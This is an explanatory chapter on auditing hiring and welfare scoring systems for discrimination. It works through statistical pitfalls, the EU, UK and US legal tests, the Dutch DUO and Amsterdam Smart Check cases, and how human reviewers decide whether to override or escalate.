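The same problem arises with past salary, supervisors' ratings and previous promotions, all of which depend on how earlier employers treated people. Before controlling for a factor, the reviewer should find out who decided its value. If applicants chose the job freely and the jobs really differ, a comparison within jobs is reasonable. If the employer influenced the choice, the reviewer should examine that step separately. Reporting the gap with and without the adjustment also helps others see how much difference the adjustment makes.

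A factor can reflect a real difference between people and still not belong in the decision. An example is requiring warehouse packers to speak a language at a native level.

Adding factors is also risky, because with enough of them each comparison includes only a few people and almost any gap stops being statistically significant. An employer that searches for a combination of factors that makes the disparity disappear will probably find one.

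### Averages that hide disparities

Pooling data from different jobs can hide a disparity as well as create one. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for a warehouse job, but 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for a finance job. If half of each group applies for each job, the tool recommends 50% of each group overall, and a pooled audit shows no disparity.

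Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, which is well above the usual minimum and agrees with an earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers.

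Analysing each position separately gave a different result. A position counted as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the share was 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact after the correction, and 15% of applications went to those positions.

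If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, since only about 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did.

The study doesn't establish how much of this was discrimination in the legal sense. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says the system "discriminated" in the affected positions. The paper is more cautious, explaining that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but doesn't necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal. It adds that the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. According to Stanford University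 (2026), they also don't yet know why the tools are biased. On the five questions, the researchers showed that job mix was hiding a disparity, but the other causes remain open.

They also found a harm that no single employer's monitor would detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. An applicant who scores badly at one employer may be scored by the same supplier, or even the same model, at the next.

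A supplier's certificate based on pooled data from many clients is weak evidence about any one job. New York City's bias audit rules seem to permit such pooling, judging by the worked example in the official guidance. An employer should ask for the impact ratio for each position and the number of applicants used to calculate it.

### Outcome tests

The outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, looks for discrimination by comparing how selected people from each group turn out. If a bank holds women to a higher standard than men, the women who get loans should repay more often than the men who do. If police search members of one group on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often. The test needs no data on people the system rejected, so it is useful when outcomes are known only for those selected.

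Its weakness is that it compares averages, while discrimination happens among people who only just pass or fail. Suppose an employer advances anyone from group A with at least a 50% chance of succeeding in the job, but requires at least a 60% chance from group B.

| Chance of succeeding | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 applicants, all advance | No applicants |
| 65% | No applicants | 100 applicants, all advance |
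| 55% | 100 applicants, all advance | 100 applicants, none advance |
| Success rate among those who advance | 72.5% | 65% |

The employer discriminates against group B, since it rejects 100 people from B who are as good as 100 people it accepts from group A. But the outcome test suggests that the employer favours group B, because B's successful applicants do worse on average. Group A's average is high only because A contains some very strong applicants who would have passed any threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can also produce a false alarm when the thresholds are equal but the groups have different spreads of ability or risk.

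A better comparison looks only at people close to the cut-off. This is easier with a scoring system than with police officers, because the cut-off is known. The reviewer could compare the outcomes of people from each group who scored, say, no more than 3 points above it. In the running example, though, that might leave fewer than ten people from group B, so she would need many months of data.

In 2017, Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel used a statistical model to infer how much suspicion police in North Carolina required before searching drivers from each racial and ethnic group. They found that the level was generally lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. Such a model depends on assumptions about how risk is distributed, which a reviewer would need a statistician to check.

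All outcome tests also depend on outcomes being recorded fairly. If managers rate people from group B too harshly, B's results will look worse, and the test may fail to detect that B was held to a higher threshold.

### Preserving or changing past inequality

The choice of fairness measure partly depends on how far the employer trusts the recorded outcomes. In 2021, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell distinguished bias-preserving measures, which a system always satisfies if it reproduces every recorded outcome perfectly, from bias-transforming measures, which even such a system can fail.

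Suppose managers have rated 60% of men and 40% of women as suitable, partly out of prejudice. A system that copies every rating makes no errors when measured against those ratings, so it satisfies equalised odds, a bias-preserving metric. But it selects women at two thirds of the men's rate, so it fails demographic parity, a bias-transforming metric.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at real equality in society as well as consistent treatment. In their view, an organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure where past inequality affects the data is choosing to continue that inequality, and should have to justify the choice. They recommend a bias-transforming measure called conditional demographic disparity, which Amazon's Clarify offers. This measure subtracts a group's share of the people accepted from its share of the people rejected within each stratum, then takes a weighted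 average across the strata.

In the running example, group B makes up 21.8% of the rejected and 15.5% of the accepted, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Within job families, the average difference is 0.8 points in version 1 and 6.5 in version 2. The measure distinguishes the two versions well, but somebody still has to decide whether job family is an acceptable factor, and the measure would not detect the steering.

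One argument against equalising rates is that groups sometimes differ in ways that matter to the decision, whatever the historical reason. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that forcing rates to be equal can harm the people it is meant to help. A lender that equalises approval rates may give loans to people who can't repay them, and a default could leave them worse off than a refusal. The law also limits how far an organisation may favour a group to correct a disparity.

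Much of this dispute is about labels, the recorded outcomes that a system is trained to predict. If the label is reliable, such as whether a trainee pilot can land a plane in a simulator, there is little reason to want predictions that differ from it. But when the label is a manager's opinion, a low error rate shows mainly that the system agrees with the manager. The health-cost case suggests trying a different label before accepting either side's trade-off. Changing the label there reduced the disparity by making the system better at finding sick people, without setting a target for any group.

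### The legal tests

A reviewer should know what her employer would have to prove in court, though she doesn't have to decide the case herself. The EU, British and American tests for whether a neutral rule discriminates differ in what can justify a disadvantage and who has to show that a better option exists.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant shows | Facts suggesting that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | A provision, criterion or practice puts the group, and the applicant, at a particular disadvantage | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact |
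| What the employer must then show | The rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means | The practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Less harmful alternatives | The employer has to show that the rule was necessary despite them | They count against the employer when a court weighs proportionality | The applicant can still win by identifying one that the employer refuses to adopt |

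#### The EU and the UK

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case about Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the EU's Court of Justice found indirect sex discrimination.

Justification has several parts, and a system can fail on any of them. Suppose version 2 of the running example arises because the system deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. Finding reliable staff is a legitimate aim. The employer would need evidence that gaps predict unreliability to show that the deduction is an appropriate means to that aim. It would also have to show that the deduction is necessary, by explaining why it couldn't ask applicants about the reason for a gap. A finding by the model that gaps are predictive would provide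 only part of this justification.

The British test, in section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, is very similar. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered an assessment that civil servants had to pass to qualify for promotion. The pass rate of minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody could say why. The court held that the candidates didn't have to explain the reason for the disparity, only show that the assessment caused it. So a reviewer who looks for the reason for a disparity and finds none has not ruled out discrimination.

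The law is stricter on direct discrimination, which employers generally can't justify unless it is based on age. Using a perfect proxy for a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against a council that gave free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council had no wish to disadvantage men, but its rule was direct discrimination because pensionable age depended on sex. A reviewer who finds an input that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic should expect the usual justifications not to apply.

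How these rules apply to suppliers is less clear. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It recommended a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

#### The United States

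The American legal test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma and test scores with no proven connection to the work. Congress wrote this legal test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. It leaves applicants with more of the work of finding an alternative than European law does. This may matter a lot for scoring systems, because only the developer can easily train another model and check whether it is equally accurate with a smaller disparity.

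In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the federal guidelines in June 2026, but the 1991 law is still in force.

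Several states moved in the other direction. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect in October 2025, confirm that state discrimination law covers these systems and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. An American employer that ignores disparities because federal agencies have lost interest could therefore still break state law.

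The supplier may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black jobseeker over 40 claims that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that by June 2026 the judge was also considering claims under Californian law. However, Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk.

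### The Dutch student-finance case

In one case, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, wanted to find students who falsely claimed to have moved out of their parents' home, since students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 it gave more than 350,000 students a risk score, using a short list of rules and no machine learning. The rules assigned higher risk to students in vocational education, younger students and students registered close to their parents' home.

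The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had developed the model with municipalities and benefit-fraud investigators during a pilot. Following work instructions, a DUO employee went through a regional list in order of risk score and chose whom to check. According to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, an outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbours. DUO assessed the firm's report and could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

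In June 2023, journalists from Investico and the broadcaster NOS reported that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. Questions in the Tweede Kamer (2023) cited Investico's finding that 97% of a sample of court cases about the grant involved such students. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that DUO had immediately stopped using the model. In March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised.

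#### What the figures showed

At that point nobody had reliable data on the students' origins. The national statistics office then supplied totals for groups of students, without identifying anyone, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed them. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces the disparity through each step, mainly for 2014, when 22% of the grant's 248,650 recipients had a non-European migration background.

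| Step, 2014 | Students with a non-European background compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The model rates the student high-risk | 2.0 times as likely |
| An employee selects the student for a check | 6.2 times as likely |
| The student gets a visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

The employees' selection made the disparity much larger. Even among students whom the model had rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees' prejudice caused this. The work instructions may have contributed, for instance by exempting student residences from visits. The organisation didn't investigate the cause further, so personal prejudice can't be ruled out.

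#### The five questions applied

If DUO had no address for either parent, as was common for refugees and other migrants, it put the student in an "unknown" risk category. In 2019, so many of these students were in that category that people with a non-European background were slightly less likely than others to be rated high-risk, at 0.9 times the rate. Yet they were still 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check. An alert based only on the model's high-risk ratings would have missed this disparity that year.

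The label is harder to assess because DUO recorded misuse only where it had looked. It checked students of Dutch origin less often, so it discovered less of their misuse. DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to show whether misuse really differed between the groups.

Two of the three inputs, education level and distance from parents, were clear proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was above 40% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11% among those more than 50 km away. The third input, age, slightly reduced the disparity because younger students received extra points and students with a non-European background were older on average.

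The remaining questions are whether the inputs were relevant and whether using them was justified. The government told the Tweede Kamer that education type's statistical link with misuse was too weak to justify using it. Distance did have a consistent link with misuse, which is plausible because a student who pretends to move out may well register with a relative nearby. But an input that predicts misuse can still fail the legal test. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, the data protection authority concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that the processing was discriminatory and unlawful.

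#### An outcome test would have pointed the wrong way

In 2014 the visits led to 1,240 findings of misuse, 86.3% of them against students with a non-European background. Another 1,570 visits found nothing, and 45.5% of those were to the same group. These figures imply that about 60% of visits to this group found misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. By the logic of the outcome test, DUO was too lenient towards students with a non-European background and should have visited them more.

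By the same counts, about 1.3% of all recipients with a non-European background had a visit that found nothing, compared with 0.4% of everyone else. A high success rate doesn't help the honest students who get the extra visits. It also doesn't show that the employees applied the same standard to both groups in borderline cases, or that the criteria were necessary.

#### Finding the problem without data on origin

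DUO might have noticed a problem earlier with a tool that Holstege and colleagues tested, which needs no data on protected characteristics. The tool repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar inputs to find those the system treats differently, then tests the largest difference on data it has set aside. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. The statistics office's figures confirmed that these traits were more common among students with a non-European background.

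For a system this simple, the tool's clusters mostly reproduce the system's rules, because the tool builds them from the same three inputs. Someone still has to recognise who those students are likely to be. The tool would be more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read.

The eventual remedy covered everyone DUO had fined or asked to repay. According to LINDA.nl's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, the education ministry concluded that the discriminatory selection had made the evidence unlawful in every case, even when the student really had lived at home. The ministry set aside 61 million euros for more than 10,000 students.

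## Choosing to accept, query, override or escalate

After working through the five questions, the reviewer may know the cause of a disparity, suspect one, or have no explanation. She still has to act, often before the employer sends its next rejections. In each case she can accept, query or override the output. Escalation concerns the system as a whole, so she can combine it with any of these.

A workable order is:

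1. Find out when the decision takes effect and whether the organisation could reverse it later.
2. If the suspected fault could affect other people, escalate it now, before settling the single cases.
3. Estimate the chance that the output is wrong for each person affected.
4. If an answer that could change the decision is likely to arrive in time, hold the decision and ask.
5. Otherwise, override if the chance is above a limit set in advance, and accept if it is below.

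| Action | Finding that warrants it | Cost | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The gap is too small to matter, or a justified factor explains it; for one person, there is a good reason for the score | If the finding is wrong, the harm stands and nobody looks again | Unfairness earlier in the process, such as steering applicants towards certain jobs |
| Query | A specific missing fact could change the decision, and there is time to get it | Delay, staff time and sometimes an intrusive question | Anything, until someone acts on the answer |
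| Override | The chance that the output is wrong is above the limit | Time to read the file; some people advance who shouldn't, perhaps in someone else's place | The fault that produced the output |
| Escalate | A fault in the system could affect other people | Specialists' time, and slower decisions if the organisation restricts the system | Decisions that have already taken effect |

Accepting the outputs requires evidence, just as the other actions do. In version 1 of the running example, the reviewer could accept them once she knew that job mix explained the gap and that nobody had steered the applicants. If the evidence is inconclusive, she can let individual results stand for now, but she should keep the alert open.

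### Why a group alert rarely shows who was wronged

In version 2 of the running example, job mix explains none of the gap. The system rejected 156 people from group B, 16 more than it would have at group A's rates. The rates don't show which 16 people these are. If the reviewer picks one of the 156 rejections at random, the chance that it is one of the excess 16 is 16/156, or about 10%.

The true chance could also be higher. Courts have a similar problem when a chemical raises the rate of a disease that some people would have developed anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give limits on how likely it is that one particular case would not have occurred without the suspected cause. Here the case is a rejection, and the cause is whatever the system does differently to group B:

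lowest chance = (0.78 − 0.70) / 0.78 = 10%

highest chance = 0.30 / 0.78 = 38%

Counting people gives the same limits. If the system had treated group B like group A, 60 of the 200 would have advanced, but only 44 did. If all 44 are among those 60, the system wrongly rejected the other 16. If the 44 are entirely different people, who advanced only because of the difference in treatment, the system wrongly rejected all 60, which is 38% of the 156 it rejected. The lower figure is therefore exact only if the difference in treatment helped nobody in group B.

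Both figures depend on the assumption that the groups are otherwise comparable, so that equal treatment would have produced a 70% rejection rate in group B too. If group B's applicants were weaker for reasons unrelated to the system, the figures are too high. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives limits for cases where this assumption holds only approximately. For example, if group B's rejection rate under equal treatment could be anywhere from 68% to 72%, the range widens to between 8% and 41%. Chance adds more uncertainty. The interval for the gap ran from about 1 to 15 points, so there could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 29 excess rejections.

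Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then more likely than not caused the harm. Rejection rates in hiring can rarely meet that standard. Group A's rejection rate is 70%, so group B's can't be twice as high. Even if the system had rejected all 200 people from group B, only 30% of those rejections would have been due to the difference in treatment. A system that rejects most people could therefore be plainly unfair to a group without its rates showing that any particular member was probably wronged.

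*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows the range by using other measured facts about the people. In version 2, the range is 12% to 47% for rejected clerical applicants from group B, and 6% to 17% for technical ones. The reviewer should therefore start with the clerical files.

### When to override

Whether a 10% chance justifies an override depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a rejection is wrongful, w the cost of leaving a wrongful rejection in place, and c the cost of wrongly advancing someone. Then:

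expected cost of accepting the rejection = p × w

expected cost of overriding it = (1 − p) × c

Overriding is better when p × w is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

p > c / (c + w)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when p is above 50%. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to 20%. In the running example, p is 10%, so w must be about nine times c to justify an override. If p is 38%, the upper figure, w need only be 1.6 times c.

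In a first screening, wrongly advancing an applicant may waste one interview, while wrongly rejecting one denies someone the chance of a job. The harm of a wrongful rejection (w) could therefore well be several times the harm of a wrongful advance (c). But if the number of interviews is fixed, each override takes a place from another applicant, and c includes that person's loss. For a pilot's licence, c would be far larger than w. No data can settle these values. The organisation should choose the ratio before any alert arrives, so that the reviewer doesn't have to invent it under pressure.

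Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of tuberculosis studies, found that calculated limits were mostly around 2% to 3%, while doctors who named a limit by intuition said 20% to 50%. This is possibly because doctors count harm from a treatment they chose as worse than harm from a disease they left untreated. A reviewer may feel the same way about overriding, since the system made the original rejection but she would be responsible for the override. Writing down c and w makes that preference visible.

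The limit should also vary with the person's situation. One of the studies asked doctors about hypothetical patients with HIV, and the doctors' choices implied a limit of about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3% for unstable ones. A benefit applicant with no other income is closer to the unstable patients.

The rule also shows why overriding at random is a poor response to a group alert. Advancing 4 more people from group B would raise its rate to 24% and the impact ratio to 0.80, which is enough to clear the alert. Advancing 16 instead of 4 would make the groups' rates equal. But if the reviewer picked those 16 at random from the 156, she could expect to reverse fewer than two of the 16 excess rejections and leave at least 14 wronged people rejected, even though the monitor would no longer show a disparity.

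#### Looking near the cut-off

Many faults shift a score by a few points. A shift like that changes the result only for people who would otherwise have just passed, so the wrongful rejections cluster below the cut-off. Suppose the system deducts points for employment gaps, and the 16 excess rejections in group B are distributed like this:

| Rejected applicants from group B | Files | Excess rejections | Chance per file | Override if w is more than |
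|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 156 | 16 | 10% | 8.8 times c |
| More than 5 points below the cut-off | 116 | 4 | 3% | 28 times c |
| Within 5 points of the cut-off | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.3 times c |
| Within 5 points, with an employment gap | 15 | 11 | 73% | 0.4 times c |

Reading 40 files at random would cover about 4 of the excess rejections, while reading the 40 nearest the cut-off covers 12. Once the reviewer suspects that employment gaps are the cause, she can cover 11 by reading 15 files. If the supplier can rerun the scores without the deduction, the new scores will show who would have passed, so she won't need to estimate.

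This search works badly for faults that cause large errors. If the software loses someone's degree, their score may drop by 30 points and leave them far below the cut-off. The reviewer should then sort the files by the suspected error, for instance by looking for applicants with no recorded degree.

#### When the alert concerns one person

An individual alert avoids most of this difficulty because it identifies the person the system may have wronged. If Unica checks Alexa's counterpart and concludes that there is a 60% chance the score is faulty, the rule favours an override even when both mistakes are equally serious.

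Unica can also judge Alexa on her file instead of reversing the result blindly. But the correction applies only to Alexa. Another student from Alexa's university might lose the same points without triggering an alert, so Unica should escalate the suspected fault even after settling Alexa's case.

### Asking the right person

A query is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change the decision. De Rooij and colleagues give two limits for medical tests. Below the lower limit, a test isn't worth doing because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the upper limit, the doctor should treat the patient regardless of the result.

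Suppose w is four times c, so the override limit is 20%. The reviewer could ask a recruiter to read a rejected file without seeing the score. The recruiter spots 80% of wrongful rejections, but also wants to advance 10% of the people whom the system rightly rejected. The limits are then:

lower limit = (0.10 × c) / (0.10 × c + 0.80 × w) = 3%

upper limit = (0.90 × c) / (0.90 × c + 0.20 × w) = 53%

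A rejection with a 10% chance of being wrongful lies between the two limits, so the reviewer should request a second reading. If the recruiter then wants to advance the person, the chance rises to 48%, and the reviewer should override the rejection. If not, it falls to about 2%, and she should accept it. The calculation ignores the time the second reading takes. Including it would narrow the range in which a reading is worth requesting, so a reviewer with little time should not request one for cases just above the lower limit.

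Often someone else has the missing fact. The data owner in the table below is the person or department responsible for the records the system uses.

| Whom to ask | Question | Answer that would change the decision | Answer that would support accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is the information we hold about you correct and complete? | The system recorded no degree, but the applicant has one | The record is correct |
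| Data owner | Which records have missing or changed values, and since when? | Missing values became common in one group after a new form went live | The records are complete, and a sample matches the original files |
| System provider | What does the score predict, what changed recently, and what happens without this input? | An update coincides with the gap, or removing the input closes it without making the system less accurate | Evidence from this job shows that the input predicts performance in both groups, and that no fairer option works as well |

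Asking an applicant why they have a gap in their employment could force them to reveal an illness, so it is usually better to show applicants the record and invite corrections. The reviewer should also ask the same question of everyone with the same problem in their file, whichever group they belong to.

If a provider refuses to answer a reviewer's question, for example because the method is a trade secret, a fault is no less likely than it was before, and the reviewer should decide or escalate on that basis. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Unless the employer keeps them longer, the logs needed to check an application from last year may already be gone.

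### Holding a decision and running out of time

A decision should wait when a mistake would be hard to undo and a useful answer is likely to arrive soon. A rejected applicant can't easily rejoin a hiring round after the interviews, so holding a rejection for three days to check a diploma is reasonable. In another example, from the EDPS, the income declared in a welfare application conflicts with official records. The EDPS recommends that the system alert a person to such a case and hand it over when necessary.

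While a decision is on hold, the person must keep their chance of a favourable outcome. If an employer fills every interview slot while one applicant's file waits, it has in effect rejected that applicant. The employer could keep a slot open or invite the applicant provisionally. When the delay itself does harm, as with a benefit that someone needs for rent, the agency could start paying while it checks.

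If no answer arrives by the deadline, the reviewer should apply the override rule to what she knows. With w at four times c, she would advance the 40 applicants near the cut-off, who each have a 30% chance of having been wronged, and accept the other 116 rejections. An employer with few interview slots might find 40 overrides too many and choose a higher c. But the system's output shouldn't stand just because nobody had time to examine it. She should also record that time ran out, so that nobody later counts the case as checked, and reopen it if the answer arrives.

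Group investigations usually take longer than the deadlines for individual decisions allow. During an investigation, the employer can have someone read every file just below the cut-off before sending any rejections.

### Legal limits on correcting results by group

In US hiring, it is generally illegal to close a gap by adding points to group B's scores or lowering its cut-off, though this would be the quickest way. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

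Even throwing out a set of results can be unlawful. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held fire department promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had passed the exams sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters.

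The Court held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case before it discards exam results because of race. The disparity alone wasn't enough, and the city would also have needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The Court did not object to employers trying to design a fairer test before anyone takes it. An American reviewer who finds a disparity therefore has more freedom to change the system for future applicants than to change results people have already received.

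EU law leaves somewhat more room. The directive on racial and ethnic origin allows member states to adopt specific measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to origin. The Court of Justice has set limits on such positive action, mainly in cases about women. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a German rule that gave automatic preference to equally qualified women in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider a male candidate's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified woman. Automatically advancing 16 lower-scoring people from group B because of their origin would probably fail under this reasoning. Using origin to choose between equally good candidates might be lawful if national law provides for it.

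The safer correction is to remove the fault for everyone it affects. If the software loses foreign diplomas, the employer should fix the records of all 38 people concerned, including the 8 from group A. A second reading should follow the same principle. Suppose the recruiter described above reads all 156 rejected files from group B but none from group A. About 27 more people from group B would advance, raising its rate to 36%, above group A's 30%, but the system had rightly rejected about half of those 27. If the recruiter also read group A's 560 rejected files to the same standard, that group's rate would rise to 37% even if all of those rejections had been right, because the recruiter would advance some people by mistake.

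Choosing files by score or by suspected fault also suits a reviewer who isn't allowed to see anyone's ethnic origin.

### Restricting or suspending the system

Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. A reviewer who has found a fault but can't change the system lacks that control, so she needs to know in advance who has it. Her report should give the figures behind the alert, the causes she has ruled out, the decisions affected, and the date by which more people will be harmed.

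Restricting how the system is used is often enough. In version 2 of the running example, clerical jobs account for 13.5 of the 16 excess rejections. Not using the system for those jobs would deal with most of the problem, but recruiters would have to read 750 more files each month. The employer could instead let the system advance applicants but not reject them, go back to an earlier version, or remove the suspect input.

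Suspending the whole system makes sense when nobody knows how far the fault extends, or when the harm is serious and hard to reverse. The employer should compare the system with whatever would replace it. If recruiters working alone would produce 20 excess rejections from group B each month, a suspension would make things worse. Few organisations have measured how many excess rejections would occur without the system, so a reviewer who expects to recommend a suspension should ask for that figure in advance.

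#### Duties under the AI Act

In some cases, Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to escalate. If the deployer has reason to consider that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. It must also suspend its use of the system.

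The European Commission's *Article 79* page defines such a risk by reference to EU product law, which requires a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A single ratio of 0.73 that might be due to chance probably doesn't meet that definition. If the gap has persisted, job mix doesn't explain it, and matched pairs of applications show the system favouring group A, the employer would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk, since the wording doesn't require proof.

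An authority that finds a breach must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. When fundamental rights are at risk, it must also involve the national bodies that protect them.

The deployer's second duty is to report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Freshfields says a serious incident can be a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. A confirmed case of discrimination in hiring would seem to qualify too.

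Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes made in July 2026, shows no change to either duty. For hiring systems, the duties begin in December 2027, so no authority has yet shown how strictly it will interpret them. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and to state what they will do if a risk materialises. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer has no such duty, but without a plan, its reviewer may have to work out who can stop the system while it is still rejecting applicants.

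### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a scoring system that predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation, after the city's own monitoring gave poor results. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city hoped the system would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors.

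The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that tested the model, explains that the city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. City officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

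The city first ran the model on earlier applications, and staff checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

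The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. In a new test, most of the difference disappeared.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It planned to judge the pilot by whether the model was unbiased and did better than caseworkers, and the model failed both tests. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original pattern. It also sent more people to investigators without being noticeably better at choosing them.

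Some of this might have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference between the sexes would have a p-value of about 0.08. But after the second failure there was little reason to continue, because the model had no clear benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off could easily have reduced the number of flags, while the reversed bias was harder to explain.

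According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the project's manager said the city couldn't say for certain that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists the system as out of use.

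The city went back to having caseworkers make the selection. While developing the model, it had tested their choices, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that by stopping the pilot, the city was also choosing to return to a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

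## How reviewers judge and override in practice

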